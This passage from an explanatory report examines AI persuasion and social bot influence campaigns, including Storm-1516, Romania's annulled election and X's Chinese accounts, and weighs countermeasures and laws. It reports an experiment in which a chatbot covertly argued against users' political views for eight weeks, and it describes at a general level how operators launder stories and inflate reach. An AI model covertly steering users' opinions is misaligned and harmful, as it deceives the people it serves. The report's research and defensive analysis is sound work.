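In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when such a conversation has to arise naturally. They built an AI assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions, including an ordinary one. For the next eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Some of the people who had used the ordinary version then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued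 openly.

Eight weeks of hints changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from chance, while one open argument changed them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The hidden arguments failed partly because they were rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to that version never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

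People who used the persuasive version were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

An assistant could be either more or less persuasive than a fake account. The assistant's users had chosen to talk to it, and their trust in it had grown somewhat over the first month. People usually don't know the bot accounts they encounter, but a bot can raise its subject at any time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that brief, incidental messages have weak effects than it is about bots in particular.

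### Why a reply in a feed is different

Study participants have agreed to give the persuader their attention and are paid for it, whereas social media users have not agreed to read a bot's reply and most can scroll past it in a second. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single 200-word message moved people by about 7 points even without a conversation, but the participants had to read it. A similar message in a feed would affect only those who stopped to look.

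Participants in persuasion studies are a captive audience and hear no competing voices. On a real platform, other users can contradict a bot directly below its post, and news and politicians' messages take up much more of the feed than bot posts do, as they did in 2016. Studies also assign people to persuaders at random, so many participants start out disagreeing. Feeds tend to show political messages to people who already agree and so have less room to change their views.

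Among the places where bots operate, forums such as r/changemyview, where people ask for opposing arguments, are most similar to the conditions in the studies. Bots can also hide their operators' purpose, contact the same person repeatedly and have other accounts support them. The eight-week experiment combined a hidden purpose with repeated contact and found little effect, but none of the chatbot experiments tested whether support from other accounts makes an AI more persuasive.

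Getting people to pay attention also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. It still judged traditional methods easier to expand, because campaigns had no simple way to get large numbers of people to talk with an AI. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise predicts that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to produce on a large scale. Velez co-wrote the 2026 paper, so it isn't independent of the eight-week experiment.

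The number of people bots win over depends heavily on how many pay attention, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose bots reply to a million people and 1% of them (a guess) continue into a serious conversation. If those 10,000 conversations worked as well as the open argument about basic income, they would win over about 2,100 people. If 15% of that change lasted several months, which is close to what the 2026 follow-up found, about 315 would remain, and some of them might vote as before. Doubling the 1% would double the number of people won over, while replacing an elite debater with an unrestricted AI would increase the effect of each conversation by about two thirds.

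## What recent campaigns achieved in elections and public debate

After a platform removes a campaign's accounts, investigators can usually count the accounts and their posts. They have a harder time finding out how many people saw the posts, whether the posts had any effect, and who ran the campaign. The table compares six recent cases on these points.

| Campaign | Size of the effort | Reach | What it changed | Who was behind it |
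|---|---|---|---|---|
| US midterms, 2022 | Six networks | Mostly tiny, with a few popular accounts | No measured effect on votes | Technical links to China and Iran |
| Romania, 2024 | Thousands of TikTok accounts and paid influencers | Large | A court annulled the election, but the effect on votes is unknown | Disputed |
| Stories about President Zelenskyy, 2023–2024 | 11 invented stories | Large for about a week each | What people posted about and searched for | Russia, though investigators name different groups |
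| Armenia, 2026 | A series of fake videos and news pages | Unknown | Not the result, because the campaign began after the vote | A Russian-linked bot network |
| US data centres, 2026 | About 200 accounts out of 200,000 | Almost none | No measured effect | Suspected Chinese operators |
| US midterms, 2026 | Several separate campaigns | Inflated or unknown | No measured effect | Russia in some cases, unknown in others |

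### Six networks before the 2022 midterms

In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the tweets of six networks it had removed, all of which had posted about the coming congressional elections. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had no likes. Most of the Iran-linked accounts posed as left-wing Americans. The China-linked accounts included right-wing personas who said the 2020 election had been stolen and left-wing personas who supported gun control.

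The 84% probably makes the networks look less successful than they were, because the total includes retweets, and likes on a retweet go to the original post. One account with 732 followers produced more than 300 retweets a day.

A few accounts did find an audience. One network of 16 accounts received about 1.36 million likes for 24,579 tweets, an average of 55 per tweet. Its most popular persona joined a "follow-back" community, in which activists agree to follow one another, and gained 24,319 followers. But her most-liked tweet was about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, turning down asylum, not about the midterms.

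An Iran-linked account called 10Votes81 gained acceptance despite having only 2,244 followers. It posed as a progressive organisation and endorsed candidates. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and the Senate candidate John Fetterman's account thanked it for its support. A related Reddit account appeared to be a moderator of a political forum, where it talked with candidates. DiResta and colleagues describe most of the candidates' replies as routine politeness, so these exchanges are evidence that the disguise worked but don't show that it won votes.

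Only Twitter could see the technical signs that linked the networks to China and Iran. Operators can fake such signs, and a location doesn't show that a government was involved. According to a news report republished by Prasashan, Twitter did not attribute the activity to any specific government. The removals came before election day, so nobody knows how large an audience the networks would have reached otherwise.

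### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put far behind the leaders, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Ten days later, the president released intelligence documents about his campaign on TikTok. They described about 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a group of 797 accounts created in 2016 that had done little until 11 November. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, and influencers had been paid to post about the qualities of an ideal president under a neutral hashtag.

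Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the second round. It said that undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. Georgescu received more than two million votes, and many Romanians were angry with the governing parties for reasons unrelated to TikTok. His videos could have spread because of fake engagement, because people liked them, or both.

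The documents compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but contained no public proof that Russia ran the accounts. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the payments for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents. The party denied intending to help him and said that someone had hijacked its campaign. If so, part of what looked like a foreign operation began as ordinary political marketing that was badly labelled.

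The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, because the public can't check it. Officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won. The European Commission had opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 over its recommendations and its handling of political advertising. That case concerns TikTok's duty to limit risks to elections, so even a finding against the company wouldn't establish how many votes the accounts changed.

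### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

Researchers have measured the effects of a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 much more precisely. The campaign, which is behind the French-language propaganda sites described earlier, specialises in "narrative laundering", which hides where a story came from. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) describe three stages in *State-sponsored agenda setting*. The operators first publish an invented story somewhere obscure (placement), then pass it through increasingly respectable-looking sources (layering), until real people repeat it on their own (integration).

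The researchers chose 11 stories from July 2023 to December 2024 that accused Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, of buying luxuries such as yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. These stories are unusually easy to trace. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the jewellery story, and it is difficult to discuss that story without the word "Cartier".

For each story, the researchers counted the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy or Zelenska along with the story's keywords, and divided them by all posts that mentioned either of them. They did this for the four weeks before the story appeared, the week it appeared and the four weeks after that. Nine weeks for each of 11 stories gave them 99 observations, to which they fitted the equation

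share = *a* + *B*₀ × week 0 + *B*₁ × week 1 + … + *B*₄ × week 4 + error.

Here *a* is the story's average before it appeared, and each *B* is the average rise in a particular week. "Week 0" equals 1 in the week the story appeared and 0 otherwise, and the variables for the other weeks are defined the same way. The researchers repeated the analysis for Google searches. They also used a language model to identify which of 40,000 randomly chosen posts implied Zelenskyy was corrupt, whether or not the posts mentioned one of the stories.

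| Period | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Google searches with the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Almost 0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| First week | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| Second week | +0.9 points | No clear change | +2.5 points |
| Third week | No clear change | No clear change | +0.8 points |
| Fourth and fifth weeks | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

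The stories thus made up about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy on X in their first week, or about 40,000 posts per story at the average rate of 75,000 posts a day. Some of these must have mocked or corrected the story, since posts were counted by keyword. The second measure reduces this problem by leaving out fact-checks. Accusations of corruption rose by almost as much as the keywords did, which suggests that the stories added to existing accusations instead of replacing them.

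The result for corruption is less certain than the one for keywords. When the researchers checked 299 posts by hand, the model was right about 87% of the posts it had flagged but had missed 42% of the accusations. The operators may also have released stories when corruption was already in the news. That would make some of the increase a coincidence, but it can't explain a sudden interest in Zelenskyy and Cartier.

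Google's figures are relative scores, not numbers of searches, and people may have searched because they doubted a story. The searches still show that the stories got people's attention, and they make it unlikely that bots interacting with one another produced the whole effect.

### Influencers more than bots

Paid influencers with real followers seem to have done most to spread the false stories. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, examined 77 Storm-1516 stories. The operators sometimes used a fake account to publish a story first, but Viginum did not find widespread use of bot networks to spread the stories afterwards. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report in which a pro-Trump influencer said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. The fake video about the US Agency for International Development that Elon Musk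 reposted in 2025 also started with pro-Russian influencers with real followings, as Linvill told Oremus and Jiménez.

NewsGuard partly disagrees, listing bot accounts among the campaign's usual means of amplification. Warren and colleagues tested for bots by removing the 20% of users with the fewest followers, and the effects stayed the same or grew. This rules out a large contribution from bots with very few followers, but not from older bots or those with bought followers. The study is therefore strong evidence that a covert campaign can change a conversation, but only weak evidence about what bots can do.

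Investigators agree that the campaign is Russian but disagree about who runs it. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that it has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) adds that its members are thought to include former employees of the troll farm that targeted the 2016 American election. However, Lyndell (2026), in *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, attributes the story about Zelenskyy's yachts to a different group, which answers to Russia's Presidential Administration. Her evidence is hacked correspondence, including a folder in which that group collected reposts of the story. The folder doesn't prove that the group created the story, since a contractor might also collect reposts of someone else's work to impress its client.

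### Whether changing the subject counts as success

The surveys of Twitter users from 2016 and 2017 found no clear change in attitudes or votes among people who had encountered Russian trolls. Warren and colleagues argue that such surveys can miss most of a campaign's effect. The surveys compare people who received the original posts with people who didn't, but someone in the second group may have heard the same story, in different words, from a friend or a politician. The comparison would then understate the story's effect.

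*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports the argument that a campaign can succeed without persuading anyone. According to agenda-setting theory, the media influence which subjects people consider important and which aspects of them they discuss. Research on Twitter has found that legislators are more likely to follow their supporters' interests than to lead them. A legislator who sees many posts about Ukrainian corruption may conclude that voters care about it and oppose aid to Ukraine, even if no voter has changed their mind. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that any marketing company would celebrate an 8% share of a conversation.

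Some politicians repeated the stories. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene shared the yacht story while arguing against money for Ukraine. In December 2023, JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that one of Zelenskyy's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. Both already opposed the aid, and the story gave them a vivid example to use. Congress delayed a large aid package for months and then approved it in April 2024, while the campaign was under way, but neither the delay nor the approval shows how much the stories mattered.

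The argument about agendas fills a gap in the earlier research, but it sets a low standard for success. A marketing company wants people to talk about a product because some of them will buy it. A week of posts about a Bugatti has achieved little if nobody believes the story and no policy changes. To show a larger effect, researchers would have to test whether legislators who saw more of these posts changed what they said or how they voted.

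The effect was also brief. The stories appeared in only 11 weeks, or 14% of the 18-month period, so over the full period they raised the share of posts implying corruption by about one percentage point, roughly a tenth of its usual level. Warren and colleagues suggest that if all 65 known Storm-1516 stories from that period did as well as those studied, the campaign influenced 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout. This seems too high for Zelenskyy, because only 21 of the stories were about him or his wife. If each had matched the average of the 11 studied, together they would have made up about 3% of posts about the couple over the 18 months. The 11 may also have spread better than the rest, because the researchers chose stories with memorable details.

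### Armenia's election in June 2026

Matryoshka, the network behind the fake celebrity videos on X, began a campaign about Armenia after its parliamentary election on 7 June 2026. PanARMENIAN.Net's *Bot network spreads election disinformation* (2026) describes videos and news pages that imitated Western media and claimed that leaked French government messages showed France had spent €120 million to rig the vote for Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan. The claim sounded plausible because hackers really had broken into the French government's messaging service on election day, but the published data contained nothing about election fraud in Armenia.

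Pashinyan's party won 49.8% of the vote and 64 of the 105 seats. The bot campaign started afterwards, so it can't have affected that result, but it could have made people doubt it. The bots presented the party's failure to win a two-thirds majority as a defeat. PanARMENIAN.Net gives no figures for how many people saw the material, and nobody has measured whether trust in the election fell. The attribution comes from a project that tracks pro-Russian bots. The Insider checked the project's evidence but did not publish the links, to avoid spreading the falsehoods.

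DFRLab reported two days before the vote that Russia was also using sanctioned non-governmental organisations to influence Armenian politics, as it had in Moldova. In September, DFRLab's *Russia banned Armenian tomatoes. A fake Politico story blamed Europe* (2026) traced an invented story that coordinated accounts and sites had spread in 18 languages within 29 hours. That distribution is impressive, but it doesn't show how many people read the story.

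### X's 200,000 Chinese accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy, for example claiming that data centres raise electricity prices. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, calls this X's first public takedown in years. X did not make clear whether it had removed all the accounts, but said that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules.

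The 200 accounts that X blamed for opposition to data centres reached almost nobody. A Clemson University researcher found that most of them had no engagement at all (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). Any effect on American opinion must have been tiny, especially as polls showed that opposition was already widespread.

In *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, Zhang (2026) points out that X did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts were for. His article appeared in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. Zhang quotes X's then head of product, who said in January that China floods the site's search results with pornography during political unrest to stop its citizens from finding out what is happening. Such spam can work without any likes, because its purpose is to bury other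 people's posts. So although low engagement is good evidence that the 200 political accounts failed to persuade people, it would be poor evidence that accounts used for flooding had failed.

X used the word "suspected", and DiResta notes that, as with the 2022 networks, a platform's technical evidence doesn't always establish who ran the accounts or whether a government directed them.

### The 2026 midterms

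Russian campaigns were active before the American elections of 3 November 2026, but the published evidence mostly describes what they posted. Matryoshka's celebrity videos had large view counts, but bots had inflated the numbers. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that Storm-1516 spread false claims about three Democratic Senate candidates. Nobody has published a measurement of these stories like the one for the Zelenskyy stories, and a candidate's victory or defeat can't show whether the false claims had any effect.

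The detection company Cyabra estimated that inauthentic accounts wrote as many as one in four replies on X about Georgia's election for governor at certain times, including the week of a debate, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Hundreds of accounts also showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another.

This is a vendor's estimate for the busiest periods, not an average for the campaign, and it depends on how often Cyabra's system makes mistakes. If the system caught 90% of fake replies and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones, a reported share of 25% would mean that about 19% of replies were fake. The share of replies also does not measure how many people read them, because many sit far below a post, where few readers look.

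Cyabra did not identify who ran the accounts or where they were based. The accounts attacked both candidates, so any effects on the vote may have partly cancelled out. Rajiv Garg of Emory University told WSB-TV that the people behind such operations may only want to create division and uncertainty. That is possible, but attacks on both sides should not count as success in themselves, because then almost no outcome would count as failure. Researchers would need to show that people who saw the replies became more hostile or less certain.

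### How exaggerated claims do harm

Overstating a campaign can discredit people who had nothing to do with it. Walker (2026) reported X's announcement under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, although the article noted that opposition was already common. Two months earlier, a committee of the House of Representatives had asked the FBI and White House advisers about foreign propaganda against data centres. Walker reports that the committee's letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. That figure measures what opponents of data centres achieved, and most of them may be residents worried about noise and electricity bills. If officials treat this opposition as a product of Chinese propaganda, they have an excuse not to answer it.

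The same thing can happen to people of any political view. After the Yandex strikes, for example, users claimed that many supporters of the AfD and Trump had been Russian bots. DiResta (2026) notes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that much of the supposed confirmation was people saying that social media felt more pleasant. Warren and colleagues quote a warning in *Foreign Affairs* that a fixation on foreign disinformation encourages people to see hidden enemies behind every dispute and to assume that dissenters are repeating what spies have told them. Foreign operators may want to create this distrust.

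Exaggeration also helps operators justify their budgets. The folder of reposts that Lyndell describes was meant for readers in the Presidential Administration, and it also contained articles debunking the yacht story. A debunking article can thus serve as proof that a fake story got noticed. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites*, leaked files from a Russian contractor listed about 86 million views for another false story, about Zelenskyy's mother buying flats in Dubai. Some of those views came from the campaign's own participants. Western reports can also add to the operators' reputation. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026), Bloomberg called Storm-1516 the Kremlin's "most powerful covert weapon" in the information war. Lyndell's investigation concluded that the rival team behind the hacked files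 had had more failures than successes.

Dismissing every report of manipulation would be a mistake too. The Zelenskyy stories did change what people talked about, and 10Votes81 did fool real candidates. DiResta argues that American politicians who portrayed research on such campaigns as censorship have made it harder to tell a serious operation from a failed one. She has a stake in this because she helped run one of the projects they attacked, but her comparison of 2022 and 2026 supports her point. In 2022, outside researchers received the tweets and could report within a week how many had no likes. In 2026, the first headlines relied on X's own count of accounts, and the finding that hardly anyone had engaged with them came days later.

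## What reduces manipulation by fake accounts

To manipulate people with fake accounts, an operator has to obtain the accounts, get their posts into feeds, and get readers to believe the posts or pass them on. A remedy can interrupt any of these steps. Researchers have mostly tested remedies aimed at readers, because they can test these without a platform's help. Platforms and governments control the measures that would hinder operators most directly.

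### Making accounts more expensive

Phone verification rarely stops a determined operator, but most fake accounts earn so little that a small extra cost could make some schemes unprofitable. At the average prices the Cambridge researchers recorded, verifying 10,000 accounts costs about $2,600 with American phone numbers and $49,300 with Japanese ones. The difference would matter to a seller of fake likes, but a government could easily pay either sum. An operator can also buy cheaper numbers from another country, unless the platform shows users where an account comes from.

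Governments can also target the dealers. In April 2025, the British government announced a ban on possessing or supplying "SIM farms", the racks of SIM cards that dealers use, without a legitimate reason. Dealers could respond by moving the racks abroad. If a ban works, the Cambridge price index should show British codes becoming more expensive relative to codes from similar countries.

South Korea tried a much stricter check in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The share of malicious comments reportedly fell by only about one percentage point. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one internet company, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. Real people write most abusive comments, so the rule might have had more effect on bots, but the breach shows how dangerous it can be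 to store large amounts of identity data.

With proof of personhood, people can show a platform that they are human and haven't already opened an account, without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a cryptographic credential to use as proof. Schroeder and colleagues support related measures, including verified accounts that post anonymously, repeated checks to catch hijacked accounts, and a symbolic subscription fee. They also warn that millions of people online lack identification and that biometric checks threaten privacy.

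Operators would probably respond by renting credentials from real people, as they already rent clickworkers' accounts. A fee can also backfire if it buys visibility, as X's paid check mark does.

A platform can also limit how much each account posts. Lou and colleagues note that Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day, or one every 36 seconds, and propose requiring the owners of very active accounts to prove they are human. This would inconvenience few people. But an operator could spread 2,400 posts over 24 accounts posting 100 times each, so the limit works best when accounts are expensive.

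### Reducing what fake accounts can reach

Removing fake accounts works partly by raising the effective price of those that remain. In the NATO centre's 2025 test, X removed 82% of the accounts within five weeks, which raised the cost per remaining account from 1.3 euro cents to about 7. TikTok removed only 4%, but its accounts cost more to begin with, so each remaining account also cost about 7 cents. X's removals therefore did little more than bring its price up to TikTok's.

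Operators can also replace accounts quickly. Meta took action against 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2024 and still estimated that about 3% of accounts were fake at any given time, according to *AB 410* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on bots. The analysis calls the 1.4 billion accounts bots, but Meta's figure covers fake accounts of every kind.

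Friction means adding a small obstacle to an action. Lou and colleagues suggest warning people who try to follow an account that lacks a strong record of human-like activity, and alerting followers when an account changes its name or deletes its old posts in bulk. They drew these ideas from their simulation and did not test them.

Platforms have tried adding friction to reposting. Before the 2020 American election, Twitter began inviting users to add a comment before retweeting. It reported that retweets and quote tweets together fell by 20%, but 45% of the added comments were a single word, and it soon dropped the change. In the same year, WhatsApp limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, and reported that forwarding of these messages fell by 70%. Both declines are the companies' own figures, lack a comparison group, and cover both true and false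 messages. A bot can easily fill in a comment box, so this kind of friction mainly slows the people who might spread a bot's post further.

Players of Avram and colleagues' game were more willing to share dubious articles when they saw that the articles had many likes. Hiding the number of likes would remove this signal when it is false, but also when the likes are real and the signal is useful. A ranking algorithm could also still count fake likes that users can't see. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose that platforms discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue.

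When a platform mistakes a real person's account for a fake, discounting its likes does less harm than suspending it, because the person can still post. Discounting also gives operators of fake accounts no notice that their purchase has failed, although a careful operator could test which accounts lift a post and keep only those. Outsiders can't measure how well discounting works because only the platform knows how it would otherwise have ranked the posts.

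### Prompts, warnings and labels for readers

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether a story is true before they share it. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues tested one on Twitter by privately messaging 5,379 users who had shared links to the right-wing sites Breitbart or Infowars, asking them to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the next 24 hours, the users shared links from slightly more reliable sources. In 2022, Pennycook and Rand combined 20 experiments with 26,863 participants and found that prompts reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by 10%.

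Prompts cost almost nothing, but the Twitter trial gives no evidence beyond the first day, and people may learn to ignore a message they see constantly. A prompt also can't help someone who has considered a false story and believes it.

Prebunking teaches people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short YouTube video adverts explaining techniques such as emotional language and false choices between two options. Viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques when asked within a day. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that text and video lessons could remain effective for about a month, while the effect of educational games faded sooner. Reminders made the effect last longer. But people who recognise a technique in a quiz may still fall for it in a feed, and an operator can switch to a calm, factual style.

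Warnings about the source seem to do less than corrections of the content. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, that claimed tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, the article influenced people's reasoning about as much when the byline named ChatGPT as when it named a human author. A warning beforehand about AI's errors and biases lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's usual disclaimer about mistakes had no significant effect either.

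In the second experiment, debunking the article's claims reduced its influence, but only debunking combined with the earlier warning eliminated it. People in the first experiment answered questions roughly a minute after they finished reading, so that experiment can't show how long any effect lasts. The article was also about a subject on which most people had no firm view.

Labels that only identify a post as automated may do little to reduce manipulation. In Verginer and colleagues' game, telling people that the other players were bots hardly changed their choices. Labels can also reduce trust in accurate material. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which an AI label made people rate both true and false headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing.

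A label may be more useful when it contradicts an account's claimed identity. In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where an account is based, and users soon found popular accounts that posed as American but appeared to operate from elsewhere. Showing locations could raise costs for operators who now need a local connection, but the software in the Russian bot farm case had already given each persona an internet address in its supposed country. Traveling or using privacy software can also make an honest user's location look false, and even a rough location may put a dissident at risk.

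### Laws in force in December 2026

The main laws on social bots in California and the European Union require disclosure or make platforms responsible for managing risks. Neither jurisdiction has a general ban on social bots.

| Law | Main duty that bears on fake accounts | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot disclosure law | People who use bots deceptively to sell something or influence a vote must disclose the bots | July 2019 |
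| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, and give researchers access to data | August 2023 for the first such platforms; October 2025 for researchers' access to internal data |
| EU AI Act: disclosure and labels | AI systems must tell people that they are AI, and users of AI must label deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: hidden marks | AI companies must mark output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |

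The California law defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". It applies only if the person using the bot intends to mislead people about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The law could easily fail to cover a bot that inflames an argument about vaccines outside an election campaign.

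The California bill *AB 410* would have required any bot that could pass for human to disclose that it was a bot, whatever its purpose, and would have let public prosecutors enforce the rule. A committee shelved the bill on 29 August 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025). California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio rather than written posts. The legislature moved its start date to 2 August 2026, according to LexBlog.

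The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to examine how fake accounts and automation could contribute to risks to elections, public debate and public health. They must also take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its paid check mark, obstructing researchers' access to public data and running an inadequate archive of adverts.

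This approach covers trolls as well as bots, because a platform has to consider the risk whatever its source. But the law sets no maximum number of fake accounts, and a platform and a regulator can disagree for years about whether the platform's measures are reasonable. Researchers who might settle these disputes still face the delays and refusals that Holnburger describes.

The AI Act applies to AI systems, the providers who develop them and put them on the market or into service, and the deployers who use them for anything other than personal purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "AI bots on social networks" among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. An AI agent should also disclose on whose behalf it acts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can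 settle what the Act means.

The disclosure rule has a large gap in its coverage of amplification. It covers AI systems that hold a two-way exchange with people, and the Commission excludes simple automation that follows fixed rules. A botnet that only likes and reposts therefore seems to fall outside the rule.

The hidden marks are the newest requirement. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that systems already on the market before August had four more months to comply. She objects that software can read the marks but ordinary readers can't. A platform could use them to label posts, but the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks and does not treat a company that only hosts other people's posts as a deployer. Operators can also avoid the marks by running an open model without them or rewording the text with another program, and short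 posts have little room to hide a mark.

The AI Act has also banned harmful AI-based manipulation since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban covers only manipulation linked to significant harm, and that link would be hard to establish for most campaigns researchers have studied. Covert operators abroad are unlikely to obey any of these rules, so the rules are more likely to change the behaviour of companies and domestic campaigners.

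### Why rules about bots miss real people

Kunst and colleagues argue that rules which distinguish humans from bots can't deal with cyborg propaganda, because a real citizen approves every AI-written post. California's law illustrates the problem, since a person owns the account and publishes the posts. The broader AB 410 would not have helped, because its author agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight.

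The EU rules have similar gaps. A chatbot must be identified as AI to the person using it, but this duty does not apply when another person passes on its output. Deployers must label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt. A volunteer who shares an AI-written post about a tax bill could therefore have no duty to label it.

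The AI Act might apply to some such campaigns, so Kunst and colleagues go too far if they mean that it never can. The Commission defines a deployer as whoever decides to use an AI system and controls how it is used, and a company remains a deployer when others operate the system on its behalf. A campaign organisation that generates the posts and directs their distribution might therefore be a deployer. It could not easily rely on the exemption for human-reviewed text, because the review must include fact-checking and somebody must take editorial responsibility. A supporter's two taps on a phone would not meet those requirements. It is unclear whether volunteers act on the organiser's behalf or for themselves, and a court may have to decide.

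Kunst and colleagues would regulate coordination services directly by treating them as political action committees, which must disclose their political funding under American law. They also want platforms to share data with researchers, and they want international standards that penalise platforms for amplifying synthetically coordinated content. Disclosure is the safest of these proposals because it leaves supporters free to speak. Penalties for amplification could lead platforms to hide posts by citizens who have coordinated openly.

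### Continuous detection and an AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor live activity for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits of the detectors. The system would check whether accounts are independent, not whether their claims are true, so no platform or government would have to judge truth. Researchers would test the detectors on simulated networks of AI agents to prepare for new tactics. Operators will learn to imitate genuine movements, so the aim is to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover.

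Users could turn on "AI shields" that label, demote or hide posts that very likely come from a swarm. Letting users choose limits the damage from errors but leaves people who never turn on the shield unprotected. Schroeder and colleagues point out that swarms could manipulate the shields' shared feedback by falsely reporting opponents and approving their own propaganda.

They also propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. Its members would agree on standards of evidence, combine technical data with journalism and whistleblowers' reports, and publish verified accounts of incidents. An impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border cases, and regulators could then act on its findings. During the Yandex episode, such a body could have checked the viral charts against platform data before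 politicians repeated them. But it would need that data quickly, and platforms have often refused to provide it.

No one has tested these measures together. The weakest is detection, because every later step depends on distinguishing covert networks from real movements.

### Bots that spread accurate information

Bots could also help counter misinformation. Ng and Carley (2026), in *BotSim*, simulated a network of 1,000 people in which "bad bots" spread conspiracy theories. In the simulation, a person becomes a believer after taking in about 72 pieces of conspiracy material. Ng and Carley added either correction bots, which turn false information into accurate information, or "good bots", which publish accurate messages.

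| Bots in the network | Average steps until most people believe | Average steps until everyone believes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad bots only | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| With correction bots | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| With good bots | 18.5, where a majority formed | 27.1 |

Correction bots only delayed the outcome, while enough good bots prevented believers from becoming a majority. The reported threshold was 1.6 good bots for every bad one. But the paper defines this number inconsistently, and under its other definition, relative to the number of people, the threshold would be eight good bots for every bad one. The results for correction bots also conflict. Networks with these bots always ended with everyone believing in one set of runs, but never did in another set that included some of the same settings.

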